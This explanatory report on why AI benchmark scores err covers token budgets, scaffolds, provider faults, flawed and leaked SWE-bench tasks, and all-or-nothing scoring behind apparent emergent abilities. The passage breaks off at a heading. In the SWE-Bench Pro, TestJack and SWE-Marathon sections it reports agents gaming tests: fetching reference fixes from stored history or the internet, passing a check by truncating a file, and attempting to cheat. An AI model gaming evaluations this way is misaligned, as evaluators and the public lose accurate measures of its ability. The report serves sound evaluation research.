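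AISI compared how long each task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model needed to complete it. The data covered 78 cyber tasks, plus 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. The number of tokens rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a good deal around this trend, and AISI has not tested it outside cyber and software work.

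A fixed budget therefore limits the length of task a model can finish. One of AISI's cyber tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

A token limit lowers the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Suppose four tasks need 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 million tokens. An older model can do the first two, and a newer model can do all four. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, both models score two out of four. With 50 million, the older model still scores two, but the newer one scores four.

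McFadyen and colleagues found this pattern on some benchmarks but not all. They measured how much each model gained from a tenfold increase in tokens once it had begun to solve tasks. The rank correlation between that gain and release date was 0.94 on the cyber tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks. Most of these correlations rest on six models, so only the large differences are informative. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

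### The effect on trends

AISI tracks a model's cyber ability by its time horizon, which here means how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable current models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14.

The token budget also changed the apparent speed of progress. Among models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The slope changed because the lower limit reduced newer models' measured horizons by a larger proportion. If it had reduced every model's horizon by the same proportion, the trend line would have been lower but just as steep.

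Suppose horizons under the lower limit doubled every 4.7 months, the rate AISI had previously estimated for models since late 2024. With a trend 60% steeper, horizons under the higher limit would double every 2.9 months. Horizons that reached 2 hours under the lower limit and 14 hours under the higher one would have been about 20 and 50 minutes a year earlier. Over that year, an observer using the lower limit would have seen sixfold growth, while one using the higher limit would have seen 17-fold growth.

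The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an earlier AISI post about the same set of tasks, reports that the longest task took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. A 14-hour horizon therefore appears to extrapolate beyond the longest task. In the same post, AISI notes that its doubling time was close to METR's figure for software, 4.2 months, and treats this as further evidence of rapid progress. But AISI's figure came from the 2.5-million-token limit. If the 60% difference applied to the whole period, AISI's estimate would fall to 2.9 months, so its close agreement with METR's depends partly on AISI's choice of token limit.

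### Where extra tokens make little difference

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing whether an attack succeeds. A model answering a medical question has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues also allow for other explanations: the models may lack the necessary knowledge, the scaffold may suit the task badly, or the model that graded the answers may have failed to recognise better ones.

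A useful independent check on the other benchmarks has to avoid their shared error and still measure the ability in question. The token limit barely affects HealthBench, but its scores hardly rose from older to newer models, while scores on most of the others rose strongly. Anyone who relied on HealthBench to detect progress in hacking would have concluded that little had changed.

Published evaluations on HealthBench and the other benchmarks also generally allow only one answer per attempt, when they state a rule on submissions. When McFadyen and colleagues allowed more, scores rose on all five main benchmarks, including by 6 points on FrontierMath, 14 on HealthBench and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Part of this gain is artificial because they counted the best answer in each attempt. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who saw only the last answer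 would not benefit from the better one.

Studies outside AISI also find that the effect varies. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of judgements about scientific ideas, raising the message limit from 15 to 50 improved accuracy for most models. Claude models gained most, while GPT models tended to level off earlier. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the accuracy of two much smaller models on 60 competition maths problems peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. A larger budget can lower a model's score if further reasoning leads it to abandon a correct answer.

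### Scaffolds

Like a token limit, a shared scaffold can lower many scores at once. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moves GPT-5's score on it by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15.

The effect was also large for older models. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite GPT-4o scores of 23% in one scaffold and 33.2% in another. DeepSeek R1 scored 33% in their setup, while its developer reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to use the scaffold's tools. Such an attempt counts as a failure even if the model could have fixed the bug.

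In February 2026 Epoch AI substantially upgraded the scaffold, software environments and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified. When it retested the main models, their scores improved significantly, so the old setup had held down several models' scores at once. Because Epoch AI changed all three things together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the scaffold.

Changing the scaffold can raise some models' scores and lower others'. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many of them in more than one scaffold. After they accounted for price and benchmark, differences between scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than differences between models did. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, switching from a general-purpose scaffold to a specialised one consistently made models more accurate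 and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, a similar switch helped some models and hurt others.

These two patterns call for different corrections. If a poor scaffold lowers every model's score by a similar amount, an evaluator can still rank the models but will underestimate them all. If the scaffold suits some models better than others, the ranking is also unreliable. If an evaluator runs all of one model's tests with the same unsuitable scaffold, that model will look weak on every benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of the gains from specialised scaffolds may not carry over to other work, because they measured every gain against a single general-purpose scaffold and the specialised ones may have been tuned too closely to their own benchmarks.

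The strongest contrary evidence comes from METR (2026), which tested whether its simple, general scaffolds had made its time horizons too low by comparing those scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and METR's scaffold, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results. For GPT-5, Codex was ahead in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

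METR also worried that Claude Code might need more tokens, so it raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million. The preliminary horizon barely changed. This result fits McFadyen and colleagues' findings for software, where most of the benefit of more tokens came before the top of the usual range. It is evidence that METR's tests did not greatly underestimate these models, but it does not show that a limit of 1 or 2 million tokens is harmless.

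METR's comparison could still have missed a moderate effect. In a separate note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better in one of METR's two general scaffolds and GPT-5 did better in the other. The published comparison used the better scaffold for each model. An evaluator who had used the same scaffold for both might have found a larger benefit from switching to the developers' products.

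### Faults in access to the model

Evaluators usually send questions to a model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), often run by a company that did not develop the model. Epoch AI tested several openly available models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. It retried a question up to three times after an error, then scored any remaining error as a wrong answer. Every model's score differed between providers.

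Some providers refused requests when too many arrived, and others returned empty or incomplete answers. Several cut responses off before they reached the advertised length. One did not receive the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted errors as failures only for this experiment, which made the differences between providers larger. For its regular published results, it normally reruns the questions until no errors remain. Rerunning fixes only errors that someone notices, and an answer that stops early can look like an ordinary mistake.

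Epoch AI found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Providers tend to fix faults in the weeks after a model's release, but evaluators want results immediately. If they run several benchmarks through one faulty provider, the new model will score too low on all of them, just when people are deciding how capable it is.

Prompt wording and the randomness setting often affect scores less than token limits and scaffolds do. When Epoch AI varied them for one model on GPQA Diamond, the score ranged from 74% to 80%, which was within the normal variation between runs.

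### Comparable scores and full ability

Evaluators have a good reason to use the same setup for every model, since a model with a better scaffold and ten times the tokens may score higher because of the extra help. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), for example, gave every agent the same scaffold, 5 million tokens and 10 hours to work, to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's ability. Vals AI ran nearly every model on one of its leaderboards in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent.

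The model of true level and shared error shows when this works. For two models, a and b, tested in the same way, the difference between their scores is

yₐ − y_b = (Tₐ − T_b) + (Bₐ − B_b) + (eₐ − e_b)

If the setup lowers both scores equally, Bₐ and B_b cancel and the comparison is fair. But the shared setup also makes the scores err together, and this error does not cancel when we estimate how capable one model is. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could take it past a safety threshold. The error also does not cancel if the token limit restricts one model more than the other, as AISI's results suggest it often does for old and new models.

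To keep the comparison fair, McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing every model over the same wide range of token budgets and publishing the whole curve. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound. They treated a curve as flat if it rose by less than 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By that rule, none of the six models had levelled off on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, nor had any of the ten on AISI's narrow cyber tasks at 50 million.

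Scaffolds are harder to vary systematically, because there is no scale from small to large. Gundlach and colleagues suggest using the scaffold that people will use to predict ordinary performance, and taking the best result from several scaffolds to find the most a model can do. The second approach can overestimate what a model can do. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which covers 21 models and 16 benchmarks, finds that single runs miss performance that is already attainable, but that simply pooling the best results overestimates it, since some of them are lucky. Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing the best scaffold on one set of runs and scoring it on another.

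Full elicitation takes a lot of compute, and nobody can try every scaffold with every model. A reasonable compromise is to run all the models in a common setup that uses little compute, then retest the most capable ones with a large token budget and a scaffold that suits them. If a model's two scores are close, the common setup is probably adequate for that model and type of task. If they differ a lot, the evaluator should also distrust the model's other scores from the common setup.

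### When a limit is the right choice

A limit is appropriate when the model's users will face the same one. A company choosing between an AI agent and an employee needs to know what the agent can do before it costs more than the employee, so a test with an unlimited budget would mislead the company. METR has proposed a measure for this, the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as putting a dollar figure on how cost-effectively agents solve problems.

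For misuse, the right token limit depends on the attacker. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* proposes matching elicitation to the skills, knowledge and computing resources of different malicious users. A small budget may suit an amateur, but a limit of 2.5 million tokens is hard to justify for a criminal group or a government. In AISI's earlier cyber study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. An attacker may need many attempts, so Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success falls as a larger budget brings more successes, then rises when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for an attacker who wants value for money, but one who needs a single success may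 spend much more.

AISI also keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. The limit makes the existing tasks hard enough to compare models over time, though AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. This solution is temporary, because even under the limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. AISI is therefore developing harder ones.

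## SWE-bench and its replacements: the same faults in successive tests

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python problems, vary widely with the scaffold, but a better scaffold or a larger token budget cannot fix faulty tasks. The benchmark became the standard test of AI coding after OpenAI released it in August 2024. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 because many of its tests rejected correct code and models had seen some of the answers in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after judging about 30% of Pro's tasks broken.

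Both benchmarks also served as indicators of risk. OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well models could act on their own, as part of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, put SWE-Bench Pro on its public dashboard partly to ground discussions of safety, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

### How the tasks are made

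On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report bugs or request features by opening issues. A programmer who solves an issue submits new code, usually with tests to check it. The original SWE-bench turned issues from 12 Python projects into tasks, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests or the programmer's solution, called the reference fix. To succeed, the model's code must pass the tests that failed before the reference fix and passed after it, without breaking any that already passed.

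This method takes little work, because programmers have already written the problem, the answer and the tests. But they wrote the tests to check one particular fix, often after a discussion that the model cannot read. In one task, a user complained that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording the developers had agreed on among themselves, so a model that simply made the setting work would fail.

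OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove such tasks. It hired 93 developers to review 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three reviewers per task, and dropped a task if any reviewer found a serious problem. Reviewers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

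The review focused on faults that make scores too low. Reviewers could mention in a comment box that a test was easy to cheat, but *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that the published results measured only whether tests wrongly reject good code. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. SWE-bench Verified therefore still had lenient tests and leaked answers, which both make scores too high.

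### The audit of Verified

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required unstated details of the code, and in 18.8% they checked for features that nobody had requested. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

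The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 found hard. It amounts to 82 of the 138 tasks audited. Those 82 are 16% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362.

One flawed task comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user reported that its diagrams left out type hints, the labels that show what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called "get_annotation", and the tests load that function by name, although the user's report never mentions it. A model could correct the diagrams and still fail, because the tests crash before checking any diagram if the model's helper has a different name.

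OpenAI also checked for leaked answers. It had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the reference fix or exact details for some tasks. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini returned details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI published examples but did not count the tasks each model could reproduce, so the audit shows that the leak affected models from all three developers but not how many points it added to their scores.

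Leaked answers are most useful on tasks with unfair tests. One task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced a setting of that name around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

### The same recipe in SWE-Bench Pro

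Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to prevent both leaks and unfair tests. To prevent leaks, they used private code bought from startups and public code under copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expected this condition to keep the code out of commercial training data. To make the tests fair, they added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the function names that the tests used. These additions would have fixed the Pylint task. But they still took the tasks from projects' histories and graded the answers with the programmers' own tests.

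OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the top score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise may come from changes in the test setup, since Deng and colleagues' paper already reports 43.6% for the best model. OpenAI then audited the tasks, starting with an automatic filter that flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers reviewing separately, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%).

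Some tests were too strict, some task descriptions omitted requirements or were misleading, and some tests checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task whose description specifies one space while the hidden test requires two.

The added requirements can stop a strict test from rejecting good code, but they can also give away the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision that kept 642 of the 731 tasks, reports that long requirement lists often copied out the reference fix.

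Copyleft licences did not keep Pro's public answers secret either. In February, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorization on Pro than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. By April, OpenAI was noting beside its own Pro score that laboratories had seen evidence of memorization (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). Models could also look up answers during the test. CAIS found agents reading the later fix in the project's stored history or fetching it from the internet, so it hid the history and blocked GitHub. Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes this way.

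### Opposite errors in one score

The shared error B in these benchmarks has at least three parts:

B = −S + L + W

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks. Overly strict tests reject 12 of its correct solutions, leaked answers let it pass 7 tasks it could not otherwise solve, and lenient tests accept 5 wrong solutions. It scores 60, which is correct only because the errors cancel. If someone repairs only the strict tests, the score rises to 72 and becomes less accurate. If the next model is no more capable but has memorized five more leaked answers, it scores 65 on the original tests and appears to have improved.

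Pro's published figures show that the top-scoring model passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks. Its score of 80.3% means 587 passes, and only 531 tasks were sound. If the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 73%. The AI agents labelled about 30 of the 200 as having thin tests, so at least 26 of the passes came on tasks with some other fault, such as a hidden requirement. The engineers' labels put that minimum at 36. The model may have inferred the requirement from the surrounding code, remembered the answer or looked it up, and its score is the same in each case.

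*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of lenient tests. For each solution that had passed, an AI agent looked for a requirement that the code might violate and wrote a new test for it. The new test counted against the solution only if the reference fix passed it, the model's code failed it and a second agent agreed that the task description required that behaviour. In one case, the official test checked that a compressed file was smaller than another. A model passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it impossible to decompress.

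| Benchmark | Origin of the tests | Passing solutions refuted | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Taken from the projects | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (public) | Taken from the projects | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | Written for the benchmark | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| DeepSWE | Written for the benchmark | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | Written for the benchmark | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

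The scores in the last column are not the true ones, because Yao and colleagues examined only passes. Their audit could lower a score but not raise it where strict tests had rejected good solutions. The rows are also hard to compare, because the first two cover only GPT-5.6, DeepSWE's covers several models, and SWE-Marathon's covers only two tasks.

The low figure for Verified fits earlier work. *RoboBugBench* cites a study in which 29.6% of passing solutions behaved differently from the reference fix. Yao and colleagues note that reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of such differences as errors, or about 8% of all passing solutions.

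Comparing models from rival companies does not expose these errors. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete distinctive snippets of code from the projects behind Verified and the Java part of a similar benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench. Every closed model they analysed did well enough to suggest that it had trained on those projects. In engineers' terms, public code is a coupling factor between the companies. If models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all score about 80% on Verified, they may all be capable, or they may all have trained on the same answers. Rising scores on both Verified and Pro are likewise weak confirmation, because the two benchmarks are built in much the same way.

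### How much leaks raise scores

Wu and colleagues tried to measure the effect of contamination on Verified scores by removing contaminated tasks. They counted a task as contaminated if the model had trained on the project and the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. Removing those tasks left 174 of the 500 for most of the leading submissions. The top submission's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, and the tenth's from 70.4% to 62.1%.

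The remaining tasks were harder, though. About 14% of them would take a developer one to four hours, compared with 8% in the full set. If each submission had kept its original success rate at every level of difficulty, the harder mix alone would have lowered the top submission's score by 2.5 points and the tenth's by 3.1. Leaks would then account for roughly 2 points of the top submission's drop and 5 of the tenth's. On the one-to-four-hour tasks, all ten submissions lost at least a fifth of their success rate, but at most 25 such tasks remained.

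The effect also shrank over time, from a relative fall of 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 model. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalise better and that the benchmark still reflects real progress. That is plausible, but newer models could also have learned the answers to the supposedly clean tasks from release notes or discussions, which this method does not examine. Others have long thought the effect was small. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench paper, which found no link between a task's difficulty and its date.

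Researchers can measure the effect more directly by deliberately leaking the answers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a small model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. But training on 1.2 million clean examples brought the average to 61.2%, a larger gain than the leak produced.

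How much a model gains from leaked answers depends on how often it saw them and how long ago. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the gain grew with repetition and could fade as training continued on other text. Larger models also make more use of leaked questions, according to research summarised in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026).

Leaks may affect rankings much less than scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compares 47 public models' results on original and reworded questions. A model that has memorized a question should do worse when the wording changes. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises all the models' scores by similar amounts. As with a token limit,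 this shared error cancels when models are compared but remains in each model's score.

Their study does not show how large that shared error is, because it measured each model against a Llama 2 baseline, and any contamination common to Llama 2 and the others would largely cancel out. Their models are also several generations old, and newer ones seem to differ more from one another. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four recent base models, which have had no further training as assistants. Each received a few solved examples and a question, and kept writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same benchmarks. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an older coding test, with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

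When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and ERNIE dropped from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's and Tencent's models lost only about 1.5 points each. This correction exaggerates the effect of the detected leaks. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to under 4%, although the model could probably have solved many of those short problems without having seen them. But it misses any question that a model has memorized but does not reproduce exactly.

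### Private, fresh and expert-written tests

Keeping test tasks private protects against leaks. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on Pro's public tasks and 15.7% on its 276 private ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and 9.1%. Leaks may explain part of the gap, but so may harder or less familiar code. Deng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of working in company codebases. Keeping tasks private also hides faulty tests. OpenAI could find Pro's broken tasks because they were public, but outsiders cannot inspect the private ones, which were built the same way.

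Companies' internal benchmarks are even harder to check. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding test without disclosing how it built or vetted the tasks. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that covers faults, hidden requirements and checks for leaks. OpenAI's audits fall short of this standard because the company did not release its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

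Questions written after a model's training ended also prevent leaks for a while. LiveCodeBench takes them from dated programming contests, and SWE-bench Goes Live takes them from recent GitHub issues. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that a new task can still have weak tests. A lower score on new questions does not prove that a model had memorized the old ones, since the new questions may be harder.

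Expert-written tasks depart furthest from the recipe. DeepSWE contains 113 original tasks with new tests, and Artificial Analysis chose it to replace Pro. The Decoder reports that changing this one component test raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points on the coding index and moved it past Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Yet Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of the DeepSWE passes they checked. SWE-Marathon's designers asked reviewers to attack its tests before release, but *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports that agents still tried to cheat in 13.8% of attempts.

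Models also become familiar with new tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares scores on 89 DeepSWE tasks with scores on versions whose requirements or starting code had changed slightly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have made some tasks harder, but TerminalBench provides more direct evidence of familiarity in Kimi's case. Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned what appeared to be hidden grading rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while the earlier Kimi K3 did so on one.

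These remedies reduce different parts of B, with secrecy and fresh questions reducing L and better tests reducing S and W. An evaluator can look for leaks by changing the tasks slightly or by comparing each passing solution with the reference. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports such a comparison for a newer benchmark, where agents' test code typically shared only about 10% of its added lines with the reference. This low overlap is evidence against copying, but it doesn't show whether the grading is fair.

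Finding lenient tests means examining the solutions that passed, which is expensive. Yao and colleagues also tried auditing only a sample of solutions and reusing each new test on all the others for the same task. This sampled audit caught 72% of the bad passes that their full audit had found, at 15% of the cost. But the full audit had accepted about half of the solutions that the sampled audit rejected, often because the task description was ambiguous, so the sampled audit may replace some lenient tests with ones that are too strict.

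## All-or-nothing scoring and apparent jumps in ability

SWE-bench gives a model no credit for a fix that passes nine tests out of ten. Many benchmarks use this all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady progress look like a sudden jump on several of them at once. In 2022 researchers reported that language models had abruptly gained dozens of abilities as they got larger. Critics replied in 2023 that much of the abruptness came from the scoring, and later work suggests that scoring explains some of the jumps but not all.

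### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They plotted test scores against training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. On many tests, the score stayed near chance as compute grew, then rose steeply. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

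The jumps looked like strong evidence that models changed in kind once they were large enough, because they appeared on so many different tasks. Wei and colleagues sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests from many contributors, and labelled 67 as emergent. These included unscrambling words, identifying irony and answering questions in Persian. Their main examples came from five families of models, built by OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. One test might jump because of a quirk in its questions, but dozens of unrelated tests seemed unlikely to share a quirk. In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei inferred that further scaling would unlock even more abilities. If so, a dangerous ability might also arrive without warning.

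The 137 abilities on Wei's list came from less varied evidence than their number suggests. According to The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*, 67 came from BIG-Bench and 51 from MMLU, so two collections supplied 86% of them. The size at which jumps occurred also varied between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance, while the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not.

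### How exact match bends a curve

Suppose that a task has L steps and that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a fully correct answer counts, the model succeeds with probability

P(success) = pᴸ

| Accuracy per step (p) | Average wrong steps in 10 | Success, 5 steps | Success, 10 steps | Success, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
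| 0.8 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The average number of wrong steps falls steadily as the per-step accuracy p rises, but the exact-match score hardly moves at first and then climbs fast. Its slope is Lpᴸ⁻¹, where L is the number of steps. On a ten-step task, raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.02 points to the score when p is 0.5 and about 6 points when p is 0.95.

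The formula contains the number of steps but not the topic. Suppose that five tests, in chemistry, law, coding, arithmetic and translation, each need between 8 and 12 steps and raise an alarm at a score of 50%. A model with p = 0.9 on all of them scores between 28% and 43%, so no test raises an alarm. Its successor, with p = 0.95, scores between 54% and 66%, so all five do. An observer might think the new model had made five separate breakthroughs, although it had only halved its error rate per step.

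If the true level T is accuracy per step, p, then exact match on a task of L steps adds a shared error of B = pᴸ − p. For ten steps, B is −0.69 when p is 0.8 and −0.09 when p is 0.99. Between these two cases, accuracy per step rises by 19 points, but the score rises by 80 because the error shrinks almost to zero.

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each step right half the time completes about one ten-step task in 1,000. On a test of 100 such tasks, it will score zero about 91% of the time and look completely incapable.

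Multiple-choice tests have a threshold instead of a chain of steps. On a question with two options, a model scores 0 if it gives the right answer a probability of 49%, and 1 if it gives it 51%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a hidden score Z crossing a threshold τ, so that a smooth change in Z can look like a sudden jump. The jump looks sharper when Z varies less between questions. Suppose Z is normally distributed and its mean rises from one unit below the threshold to one unit above. Accuracy then rises from 2% to 98% if the standard deviation is 0.5, but only from 37% to 63% if it is 3.

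Real steps are not independent either. If a model is perfect on half the tasks and gets 80% of steps right on the rest, its average p is 0.9. The formula predicts a 35% completion rate on ten-step tasks, but the actual rate will be 55%.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such scoring effects had produced many of the reported jumps. They tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, and scored the same answers in two ways. Accuracy required every digit to be right, while token edit distance counted the changes needed to correct the answer. As the models got larger, accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits, but edit distance improved smoothly.

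This is strong evidence that the metric caused the jump, because the answers were identical. Four models are a small sample for judging whether a curve is smooth, but two other results fit the explanation. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pᴸ predicts.

To look for jumps in BIG-Bench results, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the range of each set of results by the typical change from one model to the next. Results of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 give a score of 4, whereas 0, 1, 0, 1 and 40 give 40. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. Exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand. Multiple-choice grade gives credit only if the model rates the right option most likely.

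The 92% would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and the other metrics mostly showed no jump. They also rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps they had selected disappeared. Chance may have produced other jumps, since BIG-Bench's 220 or more tasks, roughly 40 metrics and roughly 10 model families give about 88,000 combinations where one could appear.

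Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images with an error below a cutoff, larger networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Giving credit only when every character in a sequence was right produced a similar jump in models that classified handwritten characters.

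Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They warned that exact match could hide gradual improvement, and found that smaller models were already improving on all six tasks they checked with a continuous measure of error. But they thought this did not fully explain the jumps, partly because three tasks still showed jumps under metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE. Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations show that these two metrics can also change sharply, so they have a fault similar to the one Wei and colleagues were using them to check for. BLEU, for example, counts matching runs of up to four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero.

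The image experiments show that a metric can create an apparent jump, but they don't show that every reported jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues say that large language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive smoother scores

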